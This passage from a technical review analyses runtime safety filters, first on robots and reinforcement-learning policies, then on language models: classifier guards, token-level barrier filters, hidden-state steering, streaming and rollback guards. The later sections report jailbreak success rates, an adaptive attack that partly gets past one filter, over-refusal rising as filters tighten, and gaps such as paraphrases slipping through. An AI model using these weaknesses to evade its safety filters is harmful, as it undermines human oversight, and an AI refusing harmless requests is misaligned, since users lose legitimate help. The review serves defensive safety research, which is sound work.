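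Here ûₖ is the model's action at step k, and uₖ is the corrected one. The first sum keeps the corrections small, and the second penalizes changes between successive actions. The slack ξₖ lets the filter break the barrier rule in exchange for a penalty, so the formula doesn't guarantee safety. The second sum covers only changes within a chunk, so it doesn't penalize a jump from the last action of one chunk to the first action of the next, where Zhan and colleagues measured jerk.

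*LIBERO-Safety* states that this design "substantially reduces oscillatory corrections" compared with filtering each action separately, but supports this only with a demonstration. A robot arm had to move a bowl to a plate with a fragile bottle in the way. It knocked the bottle over without a filter and went around it with the chunk filter. The demonstration did not include a per-action filter, and the paper reports no measure of oscillation for it, although its benchmark uses a jerk-based score elsewhere. The drone results make the claim plausible, but they come from a different filter and policy.

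Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, compared action chunks with single actions, but they measured task success. Their filter turns a chunk into a continuous path and slows or stops the robot along it without leaving the path. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, average success was 69% or 72%, depending on the safety rule, compared with 41% or 44% when the filter handled one action at a time. A filter that handles single actions either stops at every intermediate point or skips some.

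On a real robot arm that sorted blocks next to a person, the chunk filter succeeded in 80% of trials and a CBF filter in 43%. The CBF filter often pushed the arm into positions absent from the policy's training data. Römer and colleagues designed their method for moving obstacles and left stationary ones to future work. An obstacle that stayed on the path would stall the robot permanently.

Planning ahead doesn't ensure a good correction. In *PC-Diffuser*, Ku and Lyu (2026) collected 68 simulated traffic scenes in which a learned driving planner always crashed on its own. With a predictive filter that enforced the barrier rule at every step of its horizon, the car still crashed in 79.29% of runs, and in one example it swerved into the oncoming lane.

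Their own filter changes only the car's speed along the planned path and corrects the plan repeatedly while the planner is still generating it. This reduced the collision rate to 10.29%, but planning took five times as long, at two plans per second. With a single correction at the end, the collision rate was 16.91%, so repeated correction accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

Correcting a whole chunk can also make a filter slow to react. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) point out in *VLPSA* that a filter that acts only on chunks responds poorly to an obstacle that enters the workspace while the robot is executing one. Their method treats the chunk as a path to follow and corrects the arm's motion as it moves, 150 times a second on their real robot. In simulation, the share of episodes without a collision rose from 23.1% to 91.2%, and task success rose from 49.1% to 55.5%.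 Some of the remaining failures occurred where the arm needed a longer plan to get around an obstacle, which a filter that corrects only the current motion can't provide.

The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also corrects each action separately, and it updates the obstacles' positions at every step, 20 times per second. With moving obstacles, an average of 27% of episodes had a collision, compared with 71% for a filter that located the obstacle only once, at the start. The obstacles took 1.5 seconds to complete their movement, and a chunk of eight actions lasts 0.4 seconds, so a filter that updated positions once per chunk, without predicting motion, could be wrong by more than a quarter of the obstacle's path.

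The comparison by Park and colleagues shows the benefit of updating obstacle positions at every step, but not whether correcting single actions works better than correcting chunks, because both of their filters correct single actions. Like Wilkinson and colleagues, they judge their filter by collisions and completed tasks, not by how much the arm oscillates.

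## What happens when the policy is trained with the filter in place?

The humanoid robot that thrashed in front of a basketball had learned its movements without a filter. An obvious remedy is to turn the filter on during training so the policy can adapt to it. In reinforcement learning, where a policy learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, engineers can do this in two ways.

Developers can treat the filter as part of the environment, which requires no changes to the learning algorithm. The algorithm then records the action u that the policy proposed, along with the reward and next state that the corrected action a produced.

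Alternatively, they can make the filter the last layer of the policy's neural network. The training algorithm then calculates how a small change in u would change a and uses this derivative to adjust the network.

### How the projection removes part of the learning signal

While a projection filter with one constraint is correcting, its output is a = u + λ·g, with λ = −(g·u + γ·h)/|g|². Let n = g/|g| be the unit vector along g. Then

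a = u − n·(n·u) − γ·h·n/|g|

The last term doesn't depend on u, so the derivative of a with respect to u, called the Jacobian, is

I − n·nᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying this matrix by n gives n − n = 0, so a small change in the proposal along n has no effect on the executed action. A change at right angles to n passes through in full.

At 30 cm from the wall, for example, the filter with γ = 0.2 reduces proposals of 0.7, 1 and 5 m/s all to 0.6 m/s. All three earn the same reward, so training gives the policy no signal to favor the mildest one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. In the corner of a room, where two constraints are active, the policy loses this signal in both directions.

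The effect depends on where the filter is placed. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict an action's future reward, and then shift the policy's actions in the direction that increases the prediction. If the filter is a layer, its Jacobian cancels the signal along n exactly. If the filter is in the environment, a perfect critic's prediction would be flat along n, but a real critic's errors can leave a usable slope.

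Markgraf and colleagues tested both arrangements on a pendulum, a drone, a navigation task and a building's energy system. With an algorithm whose policy proposes one action per state, the two did about equally well on the pendulum. Putting the filter in the environment was clearly better on the other three tasks, where several training runs with the filter as a layer failed to converge. They also prove that the two arrangements produce identical updates for a common class of algorithms whose policies sample actions from a learned distribution.

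### From a lost signal to stalls and swings

Suppose the wall robot's goal is 20 cm in front of the wall, but an early version of its policy drives forward at 1 m/s everywhere. The filter stops the robot at the wall. Backing up would earn more reward, but lowering the proposed speed from 1 to 0.9 m/s has no effect, because the filter reduces both to zero. Unless the robot tries a reverse command during exploration, or the network generalizes from other states, it learns to stand at the wall. Training causes this stall, which can occur even where the geometry would not force one.

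A policy that learns to press against the boundary can also make the system oscillate after deployment. The robot from the section on overshoot has a filter with γ = 1 and a model calibrated on thick carpet. If it trains on carpet, the filter stops it at the wall even when the policy always commands 10 cm forward. On a hard floor, the same policy and filter make the robot swing back and forth across the boundary. A policy that had learned to command a fifth of the remaining distance at each step would never trigger the filter, and the robot would approach the wall without crossing it on either floor.

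While a switching filter's backup is in control, the executed action doesn't depend on the policy's proposal, so its derivative with respect to the proposal is zero. Training then has to treat the filter as part of the environment. For a design with a learned backup, Zhang and colleagues recommend recording both the policy's proposal and the backup's action, and training the two controllers separately. Otherwise the policy may keep proposing the same unsafe actions.

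### Optimal reward, unlimited corrections

Losing this signal does not necessarily reduce the reward that a policy can eventually reach. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever. The paper proves that a policy that is optimal with this filter in place, and keeps running with it, earns as much as the best safe policy. In simulations, training caused no violations, and the final policies did at least as well as ones trained without a filter.

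The theorem doesn't limit how often the filter intervenes. The reward depends only on executed actions, so a policy that proposes 5 m/s at every step is just as optimal as one that proposes exactly what the filter allows.

For the wall robot, only the filter with γ = 1 is perfect in this sense. With γ = 0.2, the filter corrects a speed of 1 m/s at 30 cm even though the next state would still be safe. The guarantee therefore applies to γ = 1, the setting that leaves no margin for understatement in the model.

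### Early experiments

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana at IBM found in *OptLayer* (2017) that it matters which action the algorithm learns from. They trained a simulated six-joint arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The table gives the number of episodes until the average reward reached 700.

| Executed actions | Actions used for learning | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Proposed | 5,350 |
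| Corrected | Proposed | 4,950 |
| Corrected | Corrected | Never |
| Corrected | Proposed, with a penalty for violating constraints, then corrected | 3,250 |

The filter prevented all collisions in the last three cases. Pham and colleagues believe that learning from corrected actions alone failed because those actions were initially too far from any the policy would have proposed.

A filter can also fail to make an action safe if the policy ignores the constraint. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, by Dalal and colleagues, used one linear correction per step. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), replaced it with up to 20 small corrections and also trained the policy with a penalty on predicted future violations. On a task where a simulated four-legged robot had to stay below 1.5 m/s, the robot broke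 the limit on 95.34% of steps without the corrections or the penalty, 38.87% with the corrections alone, 5.05% with the penalty alone, and 0.63% with both. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that small corrections can find a safe action only if they start close to one.

### Penalizing the correction

The most common remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

r − w·|u − a|²

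where r is the ordinary reward and w is the weight of the penalty. At 30 cm from the wall, a proposal of 1 m/s now costs 0.16·w and a proposal of 0.7 m/s costs 0.01·w. The penalty restores the missing signal along n.

A penalty in the reward also counts future corrections, so the policy can learn to slow down before the filter would act. If the filter is a layer, researchers often add the squared correction to the training loss. This term penalizes only the current correction, and its gradient is zero once the proposed action reaches the edge of the allowed set, so it can't move the action further inside.

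Training a policy with the filter in place does not always solve the problem. If the carpet robot's policy learned to copy its filter exactly, the filter would stop correcting it during training, but on the hard floor the policy itself would command the same excessive forward moves.

Markgraf and colleagues therefore propose a second critic that predicts the sum of future penalties. It did better than the direct penalty on the pendulum, drone and energy tasks, where most safe actions were also good ones. The direct penalty did better on the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to the obstacles. With one of these additions, the filter used as a layer matched or beat the penalized filter in the environment, but training took 3 to 12 times as long.

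### A soft projection for training only

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, keep the exact filter for every executed action but place a softer projection before it during training. The soft version may break the constraint at a cost. For a single constraint, scaled so that g has length 1, it minimizes

½·|a − u|² + ½·κ·(shortfall)²

where the shortfall is the amount by which a breaks the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero shows that a change in u along n now passes through with a factor of 1/(1 + κ) instead of zero. With κ = 4 and a limit of 0.6 m/s, proposals of 1 and 2 m/s become 0.68 and 0.88 m/s, so they remain distinguishable. The algorithm draws a random action around this result, and the exact filter corrects that action before the robot executes it. The designers raise κ during training and remove the soft projection afterwards.

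Keeping the training signal doesn't ensure that it steers the policy away from the limit. If the wall robot were rewarded for speed, random actions above 0.6 m/s would all earn the same reward, and those below would earn less, so training would push the proposals further past the limit. The method can reduce corrections only where staying inside the constraint also earns more reward.

That was probably the case in the tests, where three simulated carriers moved a shared load through gates and corridors. Pressing against the constraints can disturb the load, and the rate of dropped loads rose from 16.0% without a filter to 37.4% with the ordinary filter.

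| Training | Successful runs | Collision steps per 1,000 | Proposals that break a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 67.3% | 127.5 | – |
| Exact filter only | 59.3% | 1.9 | 24.2% |
| With soft projection | 67.7% | 1.4 | 12.4% |
| With soft projection and coordinated updates | 71.0% | 0.5 | 14.2% |

The coordinated updates, which align the three carriers' learning, raised success to 66.9% even without the soft projection. The higher success rate is therefore weak evidence that the lost signal was the problem. The halved rate of unsafe proposals is better evidence, though it varied widely between runs.

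The average correction shrank by 85.2% in the main comparison. Under deployment conditions, it shrank by 38%, from 0.21 to 0.13, and the share of decisions that were unsafe and needed correcting fell from 29% to 21%. Li and colleagues did not measure how smooth the commands were.

### A learned shield with an anticipation loss

The filter that Ju and colleagues built for a four-legged robot, which corrects less when its safety predictions disagree, has a formula simple enough to differentiate directly. If ĝ is held constant, the share of the signal that survives along ĝ is

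(σ²/λₛ) / (|ĝ|² + σ²/λₛ)

Here σ is the disagreement between the predictions, and λₛ, the penalty for relaxing the rule, is 1,000. If σ and |ĝ| were both 0.1, only 0.1% of the signal would remain, so the uncertainty term does little to solve the problem.

Most of the effect comes from an "anticipation loss", the squared distance between the policy's average proposal and the filter's output. Like the direct penalty above, it pulls unsafe proposals back to the edge of the allowed actions. By keeping corrections small, it also limits the error of the filter's linear model.

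When the robot was pushed or its actions were disturbed, the complete method kept it upright more often than training without a filter did. Of the prediction lengths tested for the safety filter, half a second worked best. With a full second, the filter intervened more often and the robot earned less reward. No experiment tested the anticipation loss separately, so its effect on the number of corrections is unknown.

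### Keeping a distance or depending on the filter

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) provides the most direct comparison of policies trained with and without a filter. Each policy learned to fly a simulated Crazyflie drone along a figure of eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area. Some policies trained without a filter, with or without a fixed penalty for each violation. Others trained with a predictive filter and a penalty of weight w on the squared correction, and started from states where the filter could keep the drone safe.

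They then tested every policy with and without the filter. The highest possible return, or total reward, was 250. The last two columns give the norm of the input's rate of change with the filter on. The real drone flew a different course with different inputs, so its figures can be compared only with each other.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Input rate, simulated | Input rate, real drone |
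|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 237.3 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | – |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 143.8 |
| Filter, w = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 234.8 |
| Filter, w = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 199.9 |
| Filter, w = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 154.0 |
| Filter, w = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | – |

Policies trained with a small penalty came to depend on the filter. They earned the highest returns with it but could hardly fly the course without it. With w = 10 or more, the average return was the same with the filter on or off, although at w = 10 it varied widely with the filter off. These policies had learned to keep some distance from the constraints but, like every policy in the study, still violated them without the filter.

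The penalty seems to matter more for smoothness than training with the filter does. On the real drone, the policy trained with the filter and w = 0.1 was almost as rough as the one trained with neither filter nor penalty. The smoothest real flights came from a policy trained without a filter but with a penalty of 1 for each violation.

When trained with the filter and w = 1, the drone also violated constraints on 0.22% of simulated training steps, compared with 82.8% without a filter or penalty. On the real drone, training with the same weight raised the return from 263.5 to 316.1. The violation penalty alone raised it to 311.7, so again most of the gain did not require the filter.

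Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that a policy's dependence on the filter is harmless as long as the filter stays on. Their argument holds only if the filter always responds in time, which did not happen in the *SOTER* drone simulations. In the simulated figure of eight, raising w from 1 to 10 removed most of the dependence and halved the input rate, while reducing the return by less than 2%.

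## Do these results carry over to filters on language models?

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers also put runtime filters on this process, and some of these filters use the barrier rule directly. Most of the theory in the previous sections concerns continuous motion, so only part of it applies to text.

### Filters that replace or stop an answer

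The simplest text filter waits for the complete answer, scores it with a classifier and substitutes a refusal if the score exceeds a threshold. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) tested such a filter on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using 50 jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training. With a threshold of 0.5, the share of final answers that the classifier judged harmful fell only from 98% to 90%.

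This is odd because the same classifier filtered and judged the answers, so the filter should have replaced nearly every answer the classifier considered harmful. Perhaps the classifier scores the prompt and the answer together, and flags even a standard refusal if the prompt is hostile enough. The correction would then lie outside the filter's own safe set.

Streaming classifiers score text while the model is still writing it. *PGuard* (2026) flags a token when the estimated probability of an unsafe category reaches a threshold. *FreoStream* (2026) describes the usual design, in which generation stops at the first unsafe token.

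A filter that replaces the whole answer cannot chatter within that answer, because it decides only once. A filter that stops generation cannot chatter either because, like the original Simplex design, it never hands control back. Repeated switching requires a filter that intervenes and then lets the model continue.

### Choosing among the next tokens

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, applied the barrier rule to the choice of the next token. They describe the method and newer tests in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025). Their goal was positive text, so h is a sentiment classifier's score for "positive" minus the higher of its scores for "neutral" and "negative". If x is the text so far, the filter allows a token t only if

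h(x + t) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x)

As before, γ is the share of the remaining margin that one step may use. (The paper's γ is 1 − γ here.) The filter sets the probability of any token that would use more than this share to zero and scales up the rest in proportion. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this is the smallest possible change to the model's probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the method is a projection filter on probabilities.

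Unlike the filters on robots, the language-model filter needs no linearized model. It adds each candidate token to the text and calculates h directly, so a wrong gradient can't cause an overshoot. Its weak point is h, which comes from a classifier trained on complete texts. Miyaoka and Inoue warn that the classifier may misjudge a fragment such as "It is a".

The filter was tested with Llama 3 8B on 50 five-token openings, chosen because the unfiltered model continued them in a non-positive way. The model added up to 30 tokens to each opening, and another language model scored the results.

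| Setting | Rejected tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| γ = 1 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| γ = 0.6 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| γ = 0.2 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| γ = 0 | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

Miyaoka and Inoue conclude that γ sets a trade-off between positiveness and light intervention. The table supports this only for γ = 0, where h is not allowed to fall. For γ between 0.2 and 1, the scores hardly change and the number of rejected tokens has no clear trend.

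With γ = 0, the text must never become less positive, and one text ended in "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa". Since h can't exceed 1, it soon has little room to rise, and the filter has to search far down the list for tokens it can allow. This resembles a stall, although it occurs far inside the safe set.

The filter can also block a sentence that starts negatively but ends positively, such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" A second version therefore generates three tokens at a time and applies the rule only to the end of each group. With two candidate groups per step, all of its texts were positive, while 30% of the texts from an existing method that picks the best candidate without a constraint were not.

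### Correcting hidden states

Other filters change the model's internal activations, or hidden states, while it generates text. The one most similar to the robots' projection filter is BarrierSteer, from *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026). It works on z, the hidden state of the current token at layer 20. Its barrier function b is a small neural network trained on hidden states from safe and unsafe responses, and b should be at least zero when the text is safe.

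BarrierSteer treats the change in hidden state from one token to the next as a velocity, with a time step of one token. The nominal action is therefore z_t − z_{t−1}. The filter linearizes b at the new state and looks for the closest velocity v that satisfies the barrier rule:

minimize |v − (z_t − z_{t−1})|² subject to ∇b(z_t)·v + α·b(z_t) ≥ 0

With one barrier, the solution is the same formula as for the wall robot:

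v = (z_t − z_{t−1}) + λ·∇b, where λ = max(0, −(∇b·(z_t − z_{t−1}) + α·b(z_t)) / |∇b|²)

The corrected state z_{t−1} + v then replaces z_t. To enforce several barriers, the default version merges them with the log-sum-exp formula from the section on smoothing.

Tran and colleagues first say the filter acts when b(z_t) is negative, but later say it acts when the barrier rule fails, which would happen more often. If it acts only when b is negative, the correction jumps at the boundary. Suppose b was 0.50 at the previous token, b is roughly linear and α is 0.01. The filter would leave a next state with b = 0.01 unchanged, but would correct one with b = −0.01 so that b returns to about 0.50. A tiny change in the nominal state therefore changes b in the corrected state by about 0.5, which is the kind of jump that makes a robot chatter.

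It would also explain why a larger α makes this filter stricter, whereas a larger barrier gain lets a robot come closer to the wall. Outside the safe set, the rule requires the system to return at a speed proportional to α.

The tests covered four open models and nine kinds of attack, using harmful requests that were not in the barriers' training data. Over-refusal is the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts. GSM8K is a set of math problems. Each cell shows the result without the filter, then with it.

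| Model | Successful attacks | Over-refusal | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 27.6% → 29.4% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The filter was less reliable against an attack that adapts to the defended model. The attack's success rate fell from 70% to 53% on Gemma and from 72% to 1.6% on Llama 2.

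Tran and colleagues say the filter preserves the models' usefulness. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than two points, but the smallest model lost about half its accuracy in mathematics. That accuracy was still 13.0% with a weaker correction (α = 0.001). Three of the other steering methods they tested reduced mathematics accuracy by a similar amount, so the barrier rule is probably not the cause.

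The correction took 2.4 milliseconds per steered token. SaP, the most similar earlier method, searches for a safe state by gradient descent and took 140 to 191 milliseconds.

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) presents a switching filter for hidden states instead. A learned value function predicts the lowest safety score that the rest of the response will reach. If this value is above a single threshold, the filter does nothing. Otherwise, it searches within a fixed distance of the current state for the change that raises the value most. The correction can therefore jump when the value crosses the threshold. Predicting ahead lets the filter intervene several tokens before harmful text appears, but the prediction assumes that the model always picks its most likely token.

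### Time moves in whole tokens

A text filter can switch at most once per token, or 500 times in a 500-token response. This rules out an ideal sliding mode and literal Zeno behaviour, but not the slower alternation of a sampled switching filter, such as the wall robot's steps forward and back.

Engineers can reduce a robot's overshoot by updating its filter more often, but the fixed step rules this out for language models, because a filter can't check a response more than once per token. Designers have to lower the gain or improve the model instead.

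One token can also change the score a lot, as "but" does in the sentence about clumsiness. Tan and colleagues keep a robot with sampled control safe by using a buffer as large as the greatest change in h during one step. For text, such a buffer could take up most of the safe set. The filter of Miyaoka and Inoue avoids this problem by checking each candidate token, which works only when it is practical to score many candidates.

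### Overshoot and wrong gradients

BarrierSteer can calculate the gradient of b exactly, because b is a neural network its designers trained. It can still overshoot, because it assumes that the gradient stays constant over the whole distance between two hidden states. If the filter acts only on unsafe states and underestimates the effect of its correction, it pushes the state further into the safe region than intended. This makes the answer less useful but no less safe, at least as measured by b.

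In tests with Qwen2 1.5B, raising α from 0.001 to 1 increased over-refusal from 28% to 77%. Overcorrection of this kind could contribute to the increase, but so could a barrier that classifies harmless text as unsafe.

A larger problem is that b may have the wrong boundary. BarrierSteer's training data has one label per response, so every token of an unsafe response counts as unsafe, including a harmless opening. Finer labels don't fully solve this. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures how promptly a streaming classifier intervenes on 813 unsafe responses. The labels on these responses mark the sentences where the harm begins but not the exact token, so we can't count exactly how many tokens past the boundary a response has gone.

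### A correction may not last

When a filter moves a robot, the robot starts its next step from the new position. A correction to a language model's hidden state doesn't carry over as directly. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, calculates a token's state at layer 20 from the token itself and the lower-layer states of earlier tokens. A correction at layer 20 therefore changes the next token's state at that layer only if it changes which token the model picks.

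The safety theorem of Tran and colleagues assumes that the hidden state follows the chosen velocity over one step, which they describe as a local approximation. They also state that the guarantee covers hidden states and depends on the learned barriers being accurate. The guarantee doesn't extend to the text the user reads.

A filter on a language model can't undo a token that the user has already seen. A robot that crosses a safety boundary can usually back up, and the barrier rule makes it do so, but if a model has revealed a dangerous instruction, safe text afterwards doesn't remove it. A filter that allows small violations and then recovers from them isn't good enough for such harms.

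Holding text back before release solves part of this problem. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) combines a classifier with a buffer of unreleased tokens, so the system can delete unsafe text and try again. The filter in *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) holds back the piece of text that would complete a forbidden passage. Its guarantee is exact but covers only a narrow, explicitly written policy, and the filter can't recognize a paraphrase.

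### What oscillation would look like in text

A filter that corrects hidden states could switch on and off within a paragraph, so that the model starts to refuse, returns to the forbidden instructions and refuses again. With a rollback filter, the model could repeatedly write a forbidden passage, have it deleted and write an equivalent one. In a longer conversation, an assistant might refuse a request, comply when the user rephrases it and then refuse the follow-up.

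The prompt stays in the model's context throughout, so a harmful request can keep pushing the model towards the boundary, much as the wall robot's policy keeps commanding it forward. But the model's output also depends on its own earlier tokens. Once it has begun to refuse, it may be more likely to continue, which would reduce the switching without help from the filter.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this kind of oscillation. The closest is the measurement of violation recurrence in *RBCBF*, which states that rollback and rewriting often trade response quality against recurrent violations. Its method estimates how risk builds up over the text to choose where to roll back, and the paper reports "substantially lowering violation recurrence". Measuring recurrence could reveal a loop of deletions and rewrites, but not a filter that repeatedly switches on and off without a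 violation.

Other tests provide only hints. *SentGuard* (2026) criticizes token-level classifiers for "unstable decisions" and frequent false alarms. Karnik and Bansal measure how often a response repeats the same sequences of words, which would detect a loop but not a single change from refusal to compliance. Miyaoka and Inoue plot h token by token for one opening under several settings but report no measure of how much it fluctuates.

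### Keeping a distance from the threshold

An ordinary CBF filter lets h get arbitrarily close to zero. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (October 2026), Singh, Singh and colleagues proposed a filter that keeps a margin between h and zero. They treat the network's layers, rather than the tokens, as time. Their h is a toxicity threshold minus the toxicity score of the last token's state, and the filter changes only the first token's state. An earlier paper, *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, proved that in such a model, controlling the first token is enough to make any function that meets mild assumptions a CBF.

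To keep h above a margin ε, Singh and colleagues use a barrier Lyapunov function, which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. One version is

V = ln(h/(h − ε))

The filter makes V decay towards its value at a target clearance larger than ε. In their test, ε was 0.1, the target was 0.3 and the decay rate was 2. At h = 0.2, the filter requires h to rise by at least 0.12 per unit of time, whereas an ordinary CBF rule would still let it fall.

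They prove that h never drops below its starting value or the target, whichever is lower. The proof makes several assumptions:

- The classifier is smooth.
- The filter applies its correction continuously, and the correction can be as large as necessary.
- Changing the first token's state always affects the last token's score.
- At the start, h is above ε and is not falling too fast. If it is below the target, it must already be rising fast enough.

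Real language models have separate layers and usually pick tokens at random, and the proof covers neither. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) explains when a continuous model can approximate a layered one. In a residual network, each layer adds a change to the state, like one step in the numerical solution of a differential equation. With enough layers and small enough changes, the two models agree as closely as desired. But a trained language model has a fixed number of layers, and their changes need not be small.

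Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a transformer with two tokens and a single attention head. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.340, compared with 0.080 for a CBF filter. No run crossed the threshold, but 1.3% violated the margin, which should be impossible under the theorem. This probably happened because the simulation updated the correction at intervals, while the required correction changes steeply near the margin.

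The margin made corrections about 56 times as large as the CBF filter's, but it helped against disturbances. When an adversary altered the corrections by up to 0.10, toxicity crossed the threshold in 18% of runs with the margin, compared with 55% for the CBF filter. With disturbances twice as large, the rates were 65% and 78%. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models.

### Overshoot from layer to layer

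*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) analyses overshoot inside a language model most directly. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's hidden states to make some behaviour more or less likely. This vector is often the difference between the average states for two sets of prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones.

Nguyen and colleagues treat that difference as an error that the layers should reduce to zero. Ordinary steering then amounts to proportional control, in which the correction is proportional to the current error. A constant disturbance leaves a permanent error, as it does inside a boundary layer. They add two terms:

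- An integral term sums the errors from earlier layers. It removes the part of the permanent error that steering can influence, but it can make the state overshoot the target.
- A derivative term responds to the change in error between layers and dampens the overshoot. They prove that the first overshoot is never larger with this term than without it.

The stability proofs require limits on how strongly each layer amplifies an error and on the controller's gains. In plots for both a randomly initialized 150-layer model and Qwen2.5 3B, a trained model, proportional control levelled off short of the target, the integral term caused a large overshoot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

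On 1,000 prompts, the full controller reduced toxic responses from 4.17% to 0.51% with Gemma 2 2B, and from 5.80% to 0.72% with Llama 3 8B. The best earlier method reached 0.68% and 1.21%, respectively. The controller's advantage over that method is uncertain because it is no larger than the reported spread between runs.

This overshoot occurs around a target, not at a safety boundary. The method uses feedback only while its designers calculate the vectors from training prompts. Every user's prompt then gets the same vectors, so the method can't switch on and off as a response develops. It is therefore evidence that control theory can describe how errors pass through the layers, but not evidence that text filters chatter.

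### Hysteresis on a streaming score

A filter that corrects hidden states or resumes after an intervention could use hysteresis, for example by switching on when a classifier's risk score reaches 0.8 and switching off only when the score falls to 0.5. No published test seems to have compared this proposal with a single threshold.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the closest existing method, "debouncing". Its streaming classifier flags a response only when two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial, which prevents isolated false alarms. But this delays the intervention, while the robot examples suggest that a filter should engage at once and release late.

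For example, suppose nine successive tokens have risk scores of 0.70, 0.82, 0.78, 0.81, 0.77, 0.83, 0.72, 0.60 and 0.48. The table assumes that the filter's corrections don't change later scores.

| Rule | Tokens with the filter on | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| On at 0.8 or above | 3 | 6 |
| On at 0.8, off at 0.5 | 7 | 2 |
| On after two scores in a row of at least 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop at the first score of at least 0.8 | Response ends at the second token | 1 |

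Hysteresis removes four of the six switches but keeps the filter on for four more tokens, and those extra corrections are unnecessary if the text is harmless. Debouncing never turns the filter on, which is right if the text is harmless but dangerous if it isn't.

False alarms add up over a long response. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, independently, it flags at least one token in 39% of harmless 500-token responses. A filter that ends the response at the first flag would cut all of these short. A filter with hysteresis would let them continue, but if each false alarm kept it correcting for 20 tokens, it would needlessly correct about ten tokens per response on average, compared with half a token for a filter with a single threshold.

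Under the same assumption, debouncing would flag only about 0.05% of harmless responses. The real benefit is probably smaller, because two successive scores depend on almost the same text and tend to be wrong together.

Hysteresis also guarantees less for text than for a robot, because one word can move a risk score across the whole band between the two thresholds, while the wall robot needs time to cross it. For text, two thresholds reduce flicker from small fluctuations in the score but don't ensure a minimum time between switches.

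Judging whole sentences limits how often a filter can switch. *SentGuard* buffers tokens and classifies each sentence while the model continues writing. With 20 tokens per sentence, a filter that followed its decisions could switch at most 25 times in a 500-token response. But the user has to wait for each sentence to pass the check, and a false alarm affects at least a whole sentence.
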